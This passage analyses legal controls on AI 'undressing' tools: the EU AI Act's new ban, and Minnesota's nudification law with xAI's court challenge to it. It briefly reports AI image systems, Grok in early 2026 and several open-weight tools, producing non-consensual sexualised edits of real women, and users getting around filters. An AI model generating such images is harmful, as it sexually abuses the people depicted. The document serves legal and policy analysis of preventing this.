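The last condition is that the person has not explicitly consented to the making of that material. Consent must also be freely given, specific, informed and unambiguous. A customer who ticks a box on an undressing site can't consent for someone else, and a woman who once posed nude for a photographer hasn't agreed to an AI version.

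Of the three example images, the fabricated nude meets all four conditions. The humiliating scene does not, because the woman in the gutter is fully dressed and nothing sexual is happening. The AI Act's separate transparency rules help her a little. They require providers of image generators to mark their output as artificial in a form that software can read, which only helps if someone checks for the mark.

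The recitals exclude partly nude pictures that don't reveal intimate parts, so an edit that puts the woman in an ordinary bikini is outside the ban. A bikini that leaves her buttocks largely bare might be covered, and the EU has no equivalent of the British exception for things people ordinarily see in public. The EU rule is narrower than the British one on underwear, since a picture of the woman in opaque lingerie seems to fall outside the ban. Many of the edits that Grok made in early 2026 involved revealing or sexualised clothing, and some would probably fall outside it too.

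Article 5(1b) adds an exception for edits to existing material that neither expose more of a person's intimate parts nor change the nature of the sexual activity. The recitals give as examples changing the background, adding a heading and increasing the brightness. This protects ordinary photo editors. It also means that the ban doesn't cover a man who uses AI to put his former girlfriend's office behind a real nude of her, though other laws may.

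The exception, read literally, might even cover face swapping. Someone who puts a woman's face on a performer in a pornographic film exposes no more skin than the film already did and doesn't change the sexual activity. A court would probably reject this reading, because the swap generates a realistic sexual video of a woman who was never in the film. The recitals also describe the exception as covering "mere enhancement".

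Article 5(1)(bb) deals separately with child sexual abuse material. It applies even when no identifiable child is depicted, and regardless of consent. INHOPE, an international network of reporting hotlines, explains in *AI-Generated CSAM* (2026) that the provision has a limited exception for activities permitted by national law, such as a criminal investigation or authorised testing of an AI system. This could let some developers in some countries test their safeguards directly.

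### When a supplier breaks the ban

Under the AI Act, a *provider* is a company that develops an AI system and puts it on the market. Providers may still develop models that can make intimate images. They break the ban if they place a system on the EU market, or put it into service there, in either of the two situations in Article 5(1a).

The ban applies to a system whose intended purpose is to make the prohibited material. It can also apply to a system built for something else, but an authority would have to establish that the material is a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome" of the system's design, training or features, and that a user can get it without "significant technical modification". The authority would also have to establish that the provider lacks reasonable and adequate safeguards to reliably prevent the material and to correct misuse that people observe or report.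 The word "reproducible" suggests that a single freak result isn't enough.

The recitals list possible safeguards, including cleaning the training data, training the model to refuse, filtering requests and generated images, detecting abusive users, and acting on complaints. Safeguards are adequate if they match the state of the art and demonstrably prevent the material or sufficiently reduce the chance of it. Providers must also plan for foreseeable attempts to bypass them. The Commission has published draft guidelines on how the bans apply and is taking comments until 8 January 2027, according to EUbusiness' *EU ban on AI ‘nudification' apps comes into force* (2026). Until it adopts a final version, companies have to rely mainly on the recitals, which don't specify an acceptable failure rate.

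The two situations affect three kinds of supplier differently:

| Supplier | How it could break the ban | What would probably decide the case |
|---|---|---|
| Dedicated undressing site | Making intimate images is its purpose | Whether it can prove that the people depicted consented |
| General chatbot with filters | The images are foreseeable and its safeguards are inadequate | How easily users get such images, and how quickly the company fixes gaps |
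| Publisher of an open-weight model | The images are foreseeable and its safeguards are inadequate | What it did before release, and how much users have to change to get such images |

The ban is easiest to apply to a dedicated undressing site, because its advertising shows what it is for. Such a site could in theory stay legal by verifying consent. Under the recitals, a system intended for intimate images should have a reliable way to collect and demonstrate the depicted person's consent, and a recording like the ones Sora's users made of themselves might be enough. But a site that checked consent would lose most of the customers who want pictures of women they know.

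For a chatbot, the outcome depends on how well its filters work. OpenAI could point to its published tests of ChatGPT Images 2.0, and a regulator might accept those results, though it would want to run its own tests. xAI would have had more trouble defending Grok as it was in February and March 2026, when users could still get it to remove clothing. The ban doesn't apply to anything Grok did before December.

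The ban's reach is least clear for open-weight models. The AI Act exempts many free and open-source systems from its other duties, but not from its prohibitions. A publisher could still argue that a file of parameters is only a *model*, which the Act distinguishes from a complete AI *system*. That argument wouldn't help someone who puts a working tool online. Stan (2026), in *Hugging Face hosts the AI that undresses people, report finds*, reports that a European watchdog found that seven of nine leading image tools on Hugging Face would undress a woman in response to a plain request.

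If users have to alter the model first, the case depends on what counts as a significant technical modification. Leaving out a separate filter program, as users could with the first Stable Diffusion, hardly seems significant. Retraining the model on nude pictures probably is. Downloading an adapter that somebody else trained is harder to classify, because it takes no technical skill but may change what the model can do as much as retraining would. The regulation doesn't settle this point, which is probably the most important one for the guidelines to clarify.

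The recitals also accept that corrective measures have to be reasonable given how a provider released its system. This means that providers of open-weight models have to rely mostly on precautions taken before release.

### The narrower rule for users

People who use an AI system break the ban only if their purpose is to make the prohibited material. The ban covers someone who gets around a lawful system's filters to do so, but not someone who gets a nude by accident or uses a badly protected model to draw landscapes.

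Stanciuc writes that the rule covers anyone who uses an app for this purpose, which may be too broad. The rule applies to *deployers*, and the AI Act's definition excludes people who use a system in a personal, non-professional activity. A man who sells fabricated nudes is clearly a deployer, but a teenager who undresses a classmate to amuse his friends could argue that he isn't. A regulator could answer that sexually abusing someone else is not a personal activity.

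National criminal law is therefore likely to matter more for individual abusers. Directive 2024/1385, an EU law on violence against women, requires member states by June 2027 to make it a crime to share intimate images without consent, including manipulated ones. It doesn't require them to criminalise making such an image without sharing it, which is now a crime in England and Wales. The EU's recitals restate that member states may not punish a person twice for the same conduct under both criminal law and the AI Act.

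### Fines and enforcement

The maximum fine is €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide annual turnover. The higher amount applies to large companies and the lower to small and medium-sized ones (Jarovsky, 2026, *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*).

That difference matters a great deal for undressing sites. Lakatos and Mantzarlis estimate that the 85 sites they reviewed earned an average of at most about $424,000 a year each. Seven per cent of that is just under $30,000, less than a third of what one operator agreed to pay San Francisco. The busiest services earn far more than the average, and one owner may run several sites. Still, many sites could absorb the maximum fine as a business expense, and an order to withdraw the system from the market would threaten them more.

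National authorities are the main enforcers, according to *EU ban on AI nudification apps takes effect* (Kitson, 2026). The AI Office, part of the European Commission, supervises systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model, which would normally include ChatGPT. The Commission also has powers over AI systems built into the largest platforms, such as Grok on X. For these systems, the recitals make the platform's risk assessment under the Digital Services Act the starting point. X's published assessments didn't mention Grok, so they would have been of little use, though the AI Office can still investigate for itself.

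EUbusiness reports that individuals and organisations can complain to the authorities about a violation or go directly to court. Either step is effective against an undressing site only if someone finds out who runs it. INHOPE notes that the AI Act can apply to providers outside the EU whose systems are on the EU market, but many of the sites' owners are unknown.

### The first days

Nine of the ten most popular undressing websites were still reachable in the EU on the afternoon of 2 December, according to NewsIreland.EU's *EU bans AI ‘nudification’ but apps still online* (2026). Agora Digitale Transformation, a German think tank, made the count in research commissioned by Green members of the European Parliament. The ten sites had more than 38 million visits worldwide in October, including over six million from the EU. The one site that appeared to be down was governed by Estonian law.

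Lena Schilling, an Austrian Green member who has been a target of deepfakes, compared an unenforced ban to "a speed limit without speed cameras". Her warning is fair, but it is too early to judge the ban. No authority could have investigated and fined a company on the first day, though the operators had known the date since July and most of them evidently saw no reason to leave. Agora's count is more useful as a baseline. If Agora repeats it in six months and finds the same nine sites, with the same six million European visits, the ban will have failed in its easiest cases.

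Some of the enforcers are also new. Google and Meta have their European headquarters in Ireland, whose AI Office was five months old when the ban began.

The Commission began by sending formal requests for information under the Digital Services Act to Google Play, Apple's App Store, Google Search and Meta, which lead people to the tools. It asked whether they had properly assessed the risk of fuelling gender-based violence, and what they were doing to stop users, including minors, from downloading illegal apps. The answers may lead to an investigation, but a request is not a finding that a company broke the law.

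These companies control access to apps but have less influence over websites, because many customers go directly to the busiest sites. The Commission's requests also didn't include Cloudflare, which serves many of the sites.

### Is the standard too vague?

Developers face fines of up to €35 million, so they will want to know in advance what "reasonable", "adequate" and "reliably" mean. In *Addition to the AI Act*, an April brief for the campaign group AlgorithmWatch, Podgoršek and Vieth-Ditlmann (2026) supported a ban but wanted it drafted carefully so that it would not catch legitimate uses. A cautious company may block medical pictures, art or swimwear, and OpenAI's own tests show that stricter checks also stop more legitimate requests.

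The final text partly addresses this concern. It excludes invented people, unrealistic art and anyone who consents, and its recitals protect medical uses, even for an unconscious patient in an emergency. A more exact technical rule would also become outdated. A filter required in 2024 might have checked only the wording of requests and missed a user who attaches a picture of the outfit he wants.

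The vagueness seems acceptable for a company like OpenAI or xAI, which can test its system every week and fix what it finds. It is a more serious problem for a small team releasing an open-weight model, because the team has only one chance to choose its safeguards and can't know whether a regulator will later consider them adequate. Clear examples in the guidelines would help such a team far more than they would help a large company.

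### Did Europe need another law?

Vergnolle questions whether a new ban was better than vigorously enforcing existing rules such as the Digital Services Act. Data protection law also already applied. Biometric Update's *Europe formalizes concerns about GenAI enabled nonconsensual deepfakes* describes a joint statement in which 61 privacy authorities around the world reminded companies that their AI systems had to comply with the law.

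Supporters of the ban reply that the older rules left a gap. Michael McNamara, who helped lead the Parliament's work on it, told Euronews (2026) that people perceived a "lacuna in the law". According to Tech Policy Press' *EU moves to regulate AI nudification but key challenges remain*, the Digital Services Act applies to online platforms and search engines, so it could cover Grok inside X but not a separate undressing app.

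This reply is convincing for the Digital Services Act but less so for data protection law, which can apply to any company that processes photographs of people in Europe. However, a data protection authority must examine what a company did with particular people's data, whereas the new ban lets an authority act against the tool itself, before anyone has used it on a particular woman. This is a real advantage against undressing sites, but the ban adds less against Grok because the Commission already had a law it could enforce.

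In *Targeted and Ignored*, an October brief for Agora, Shultz, Heumann and colleagues (2026) criticised the existing rules for acting only after the harm, depending on victims' reports and placing the strongest duties on the largest platforms. They had searched 200 websites for the names of all 720 members of the European Parliament, and reported that one in six female members were depicted in deepfake pornography or associated with it. They used "associated" broadly. They found manipulated sexual images of eight members, all women, while another category covered 22 members whose names appeared on "gateway" pages, which put links to undressing tools beside a person's biography or portrait.

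Shultz and colleagues want the ban to also cover gateway pages and the misuse of open-weight models. A page that only links to a tool probably doesn't place an AI system on the market, so its owner may escape the ban even if the tool's provider doesn't. They also point out that EU law sets no fixed deadline for removing these images, while the United States and Britain require removal within 48 hours. The ban doesn't add a deadline, so a woman in the EU whose picture is already online still has to rely on the older rules to get it taken down.

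## Minnesota's ban and xAI's lawsuit against it

Minnesota's ban on undressing tools, the first in an American state, took effect on 1 August 2026, four months before the European ban. xAI had sued to block Minnesota's law five days earlier. A federal appeals court has since suspended the law while it considers whether the judge in the case should have done so.

### What the law forbids

The state's House of Representatives passed the bill by 132 votes to 1 and its Senate by 65 to 0. The Minnesota Legislature's *Chapter 72--H.F.No. 1606* bars anyone who "owns or controls" a website, app, program or other service from letting users nudify a picture with it, or nudifying one for them. A picture is nudified if it shows an intimate part of an identifiable person that an original picture did not show, and is realistic enough that a reasonable person would believe the part is that person's. The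 law also forbids promoting such a service, a ban that could apply to people who post referral links on Reddit.

The law is unusually broad because of how it defines "intimate part". The definition covers the genital area, groin, inner thigh, buttocks and breast, according to the Minnesota Attorney General's Office's *Attorney General Ellison files opposition to latest X.AI attempt* (2026). Lawmakers took this list from the state's sexual assault law, which uses it to define where people must not touch others without consent. When the list is used to restrict images, it includes parts of the body that many people leave uncovered at the beach.

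The text of Minnesota's ban does not make consent or safeguards a defence. A company that blocks 99 of 100 abusive requests still seems to break the law if the last one succeeds, whereas under the EU ban it could argue that its safeguards were adequate. A company could reply that it doesn't "allow" what it tries to prevent, but the state hasn't used that reading to defend the law.

The only exemption is for services that require "technical skill", meaning that a human must use substantial skill and judgment to shape the result. This exempts ordinary Photoshop work. It is less clear whether it exempts open-weight models. Installing one can be difficult, but once it is running, a user may need only a short request to shape the picture.

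The attorney general can seek up to $500,000 for each unlawful access, download or use. A single edit could cost a company five times what one operator of undressing sites paid to settle with San Francisco. The person depicted can also sue for punitive damages, legal fees, a court order and up to three times their actual losses. The law does not penalize users who only make a picture.

The table applies the ban to the three example images and to three other pictures, assuming that an automatic AI service made each one:

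| Picture | Does the ban apply? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Fabricated nude | Yes | It realistically shows parts that the original did not |
| Bikini edit | Very probably | It is likely to show her inner thighs and part of her breasts |
| Humiliating scene | No | She is fully dressed |
| A nude that a woman makes of herself | Yes | Her consent makes no difference |
| A preview of breast surgery, made from a clothed photograph | Probably | The law has no medical exception |
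| A cartoon of a naked politician | No | Nobody would take the body for the politician's own |

Minnesota's ban covers editing a photograph to show someone in a bikini, which the federal, British and EU laws mostly leave out. But the same wording would seem to forbid a clothing shop's app that shows a customer in a swimsuit she is thinking of buying. A surgeon could avoid the ban by starting from a photograph in which the patient's breasts are already bare.

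### What xAI argues

X, another Musk company, sued Minnesota in 2025 over its ban on election deepfakes, arguing that the ban violated free speech, was too vague and conflicted with Section 230, according to The Star's *Musk's X sues to block Minnesota 'deepfake' law over free speech concerns* (2025). The new case is narrower, as AI Challenge Watch's *X.AI LLC v. Ellison* lists only First Amendment claims: that the law restricts speech because of its content, and that it is overbroad.

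xAI accepts that Minnesota may try to stop people from sharing fabricated nudes of others without consent. Its objections to this law, as quoted and answered in the Minnesota Attorney General's Office's *Memorandum of Law in Opposition to X.AI’s Motion for a Preliminary Injunction* (2026), are that:

- it covers pictures that contain no nudity
- it has no exceptions for political, artistic, medical, journalistic or similar work
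- it forbids edits that the person depicted wants
- it punishes companies that prohibit nudification and enforce their rules
- it applies when a user makes a picture, even if nobody shares it

xAI adds that Minnesota could rely on less restrictive laws, such as the TAKE IT DOWN Act and the state's own deepfake law. Reason's *Minnesota’s nudification ban could punish people over parodies and stripped-down selfies* (2026) makes a similar complaint about breadth, though the penalties would fall on the companies that supply the tools, not on the people who use them.

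### The state's defence

The bill's chief author, Jessica Hanson, told a House committee in February that the apps were in nearly every app store and that lawmakers were "already arriving too late". Three women then testified that a man they knew and trusted had made sexual images of them. He had done the same to more than 80 women, in one case using a family photograph from a private Facebook account. One of the three missed two months of work and went into debt while recovering and helping notify the others.

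Their evidence supports acting before anyone shares a picture. The state argues that laws on sharing work only if someone finds the image, and that criminal penalties also require police to be able to identify the offender. It compares relying on these measures to putting out buckets instead of fixing a leak.

The state also uses xAI's own figures to argue that enforcement after the fact hasn't been enough. In 2026 the company had suspended 50,000 accounts and made more than 70,000 reports to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children, and the complaint cites 244 arrests. xAI can present the same figures as proof that it enforces its rules. Neither side has shown how many lawful Grok images the ban would forbid, which matters for the overbreadth claim.

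### Is a rule about a tool a rule about speech?

The First Amendment generally protects making a picture as well as publishing it, with exceptions such as obscenity and sexual images of real children. A person who asks Grok for a satirical picture of a president is therefore probably exercising a constitutional right, but it is less clear whether xAI is exercising one too.

Minnesota argues that xAI only supplies a tool and expresses nothing by doing so. It also argues that xAI can't rely on its users' rights, because xAI forbids the requests in question and has sued users for making them. This second argument is strong for abusive requests but weaker for the shop's customer or the satirist, whose interests are closer to xAI's.

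xAI relies partly on *Minneapolis Star v. Minnesota Commissioner of Revenue* (1983), in which the Supreme Court struck down a special tax on the ink and paper that newspapers used. Ink expresses nothing, but taxing it made publishing more expensive. Minnesota replies that the newspaper in that case was itself a speaker. That is a real difference, but it can't be the whole answer. A ban on cameras that can photograph protests would restrict photographers even if the manufacturer had nothing to say.

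If the law does restrict speech, a court must then decide how closely to examine it. A law that restricts speech because of its content normally has to pass *strict scrutiny*, which means the state must have a compelling reason for the law and no less restrictive measure would work as well. A content-neutral law faces an easier test, *intermediate scrutiny*, which requires it to serve an important interest without restricting substantially more speech than necessary.

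Minnesota argues that its law is neutral because it regulates what a tool can do. It cites *Green v. Department of Justice* (2024), in which a federal appeals court upheld a ban on tools for breaking copy protection and compared them to lock picks for breaking into bookstores. The comparison is limited because a lock pick works whatever the books are about, while nobody can tell whether Grok has violated Minnesota's law without looking at what the picture shows. Courts sometimes treat a law as neutral even when officials have to look at the content, and the state says it is concerned with harm to the person depicted, not with any message. Still, xAI seems to have the better argument on this point.

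### What courts have said about real intimate images

The ban might survive strict scrutiny. In *State v. Casillas* (2020), a man had accessed a former girlfriend's accounts without permission and shared a sexual video of her. He argued that Minnesota's law against sharing such images violated the First Amendment. The state's supreme court applied strict scrutiny and upheld the law, because protecting people from this invasion of privacy was a compelling interest and the law was narrowly drafted. The supreme courts of Vermont and Illinois had upheld similar laws in 2019, though Illinois applied a less demanding test.

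The state's brief cites *Casillas* for the idea that the Constitution doesn't protect these images at all. That overstates the ruling, because the court applied strict scrutiny, which unprotected speech doesn't require. The older law survived because of its limits. It required intentional sharing, a lack of consent that the defendant knew or should have known about, and circumstances in which the victim could reasonably expect privacy, and it listed exceptions. The nudification ban has none of these limits, which makes it harder to defend.

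*Casillas* also concerned real images, so for fabricated ones the state has to rely less on privacy and more on protecting dignity and preventing sexual abuse. A court could well find those interests compelling too, and xAI hardly disputes that they are.

### Overbreadth and the shirtless politician

Usually someone who challenges a law has to show that it violates their own rights. The overbreadth doctrine is an exception for free speech, to protect people who stay silent for fear of punishment. Under it, a court can strike down a whole law if its unconstitutional applications are substantial compared with its legitimate ones. A few odd examples aren't enough. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court stressed that courts have to consider the full range of cases a law covers.

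xAI's examples include a male politician turned into a shirtless strongman. The state gives two answers that don't fit together well. One is that anyone may make this picture with Photoshop, as long as they don't use an automatic tool, which implies that the ban covers the AI version. The other is that the law exempts all parody, because nobody could reasonably take parody as fact. But the law asks whether viewers would believe that the body part belongs to the person, not whether they would believe the scene. Viewers might know that a president never entered a boxing ring and still take the bare chest for his.

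The state is clearer about swimwear. It argues that a swimmer photographed in a Speedo chose to appear that way, while a clothed man whom AI has redrawn in one did not, and the ban covers only the second picture. This is a good reason to protect the woman in the bikini edit, but it doesn't explain why the law should stop a man from editing his own photograph. The state replies that consenting adults can take a nude photograph instead, but that doesn't help a patient who wants to see the likely result of surgery.

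The law seems more vulnerable to challenge over these consensual uses than over satire, because they are ordinary and banning them protects nobody who appears in the picture. The state's best reply is that they are rare compared with the abuse, and xAI has so far offered no figures showing otherwise.

### The rulings so far

The courts have mostly ruled on timing. On 31 July, Judge Donovan Frank refused to block the law before it took effect because xAI had waited nearly three months after the governor signed it, according to the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order* (2026). On 4 September, he refused a longer injunction for similar reasons. He also found that the public interest "tips steeply in favor of the State", as quoted in the Minnesota Attorney General's Office's *Judge again denies X.AI’s attempt to block Minnesota’s AI nudification ban* (2026).

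He had a recent precedent for this. In February, the Eighth Circuit, the region's federal appeals court, had refused to block Minnesota's election deepfake law for a legislator who waited 16 months, according to Bloomberg Law's *Minnesota Political Deepfake Ban to Stay in Place During Lawsuit* (2026). xAI's delay was much shorter.

The US Justice Department filed in support of xAI's challenge in August (Constantin, *DOJ backs xAI in fight over Minnesota nudify ban*, 2026). On 2 October the Eighth Circuit put the law on hold during xAI's appeal (MPR News, *U.S. appeals court blocks Minnesota law barring 'nudified' photos in XAI lawsuit*, 2026). The order was one sentence long and gave no reasons, according to Bot Mutiny's *Appeals Court Pauses Minnesota's AI Nudification Ban as xAI Appeals* (2026). Courts usually consider a challenger's chance of winning before they grant such an order, so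 the order is a bad sign for the state, but it doesn't settle whether the law is constitutional. The appeal was still under review in early November. xAI sued only the attorney general, so the order may not stop victims from bringing their own claims in state court.

Kosseff (2026) suggests in *Musk's Minnesota Deepfake Fight Could Define AI's First Amendment* that the appeal may settle what state of mind an AI company must have before a state can hold it liable. If the court requires knowledge or carelessness, other states could still ban these tools, but they would have to word their laws differently from Minnesota's.

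### Section 230 and pictures a company's own system makes

The Minnesota law leaves Section 230's protections unchanged, so a company could still use them as a defense against a fine or a victim's claim. Because Section 230 covers only content that somebody else provided, the outcome for a picture made by the company's own model depends largely on whether the company counts as its provider.

A company can argue that the user created the image, because he chose the photograph, wrote the request and decided what the result should show, while the model only carried out his instructions. xAI's complaint describes Grok's output as images "that users create". The state's brief unintentionally helps this argument. It quotes *Dyroff v. Ultimate Software* (2019) to show that Grok is a mere tool, but in that case Section 230 protected a website because its features only helped users to communicate.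 If Grok adds nothing, as the state maintains, xAI looks more like that website.

The argument against immunity is stronger. Under the Minnesota law, the picture is unlawful because it shows a body part that the original did not. The model drew that part, which the user never supplied, so the company seems to contribute as directly as it could to what makes the picture unlawful. A victim could also argue that she is suing over a badly designed product rather than published content. A federal appeals court accepted a similar argument in *Lemmon v. Snap* (2021), about a photo filter that displayed how fast the user was travelling.

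App stores and hosting companies have a better claim to immunity, since other people supply the tools they carry. Law professor Alan Rozenshtein said more broadly in MPR News' *Elon Musk's social media platform X sues Minnesota over political deepfake ban* (2025) that only the federal government can regulate platforms because of Section 230. He was discussing deepfakes that users post, and his point is much less convincing for a company that generates the picture itself.

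### What a narrower law could say

Minnesota could fix most of the drafting problems without limiting the law to pictures that are shared. A revised law might forbid a company from letting users make realistic intimate pictures of an identifiable person without that person's consent, if the company knew its service was producing such pictures or had failed to take reasonable precautions. The company would break the law when its system made the picture, even if the user never shared it.

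The consent rule would need some proof of consent, such as a recording like Sora's. The fault requirement would protect a company whose good filter occasionally fails, but it would do little to protect a site that advertises undressing people.

Lawmakers would also have to choose which body parts to include. The Minnesota Legislature's original bill took its definition from the state's law on sexual deepfakes, which covers only the genitals, pubic area, anus and female nipples. Returning to that definition would answer the complaint about pictures without nudity, but would leave out the bikini edit. Keeping the longer list may be better if the law also allows pictures made with consent, because the shop's customer and the surgeon's patient have agreed to theirs. The shirtless politician has not, so the law would still need an exception for satire and news, perhaps one that doesn't apply to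 nudity or sexual acts.
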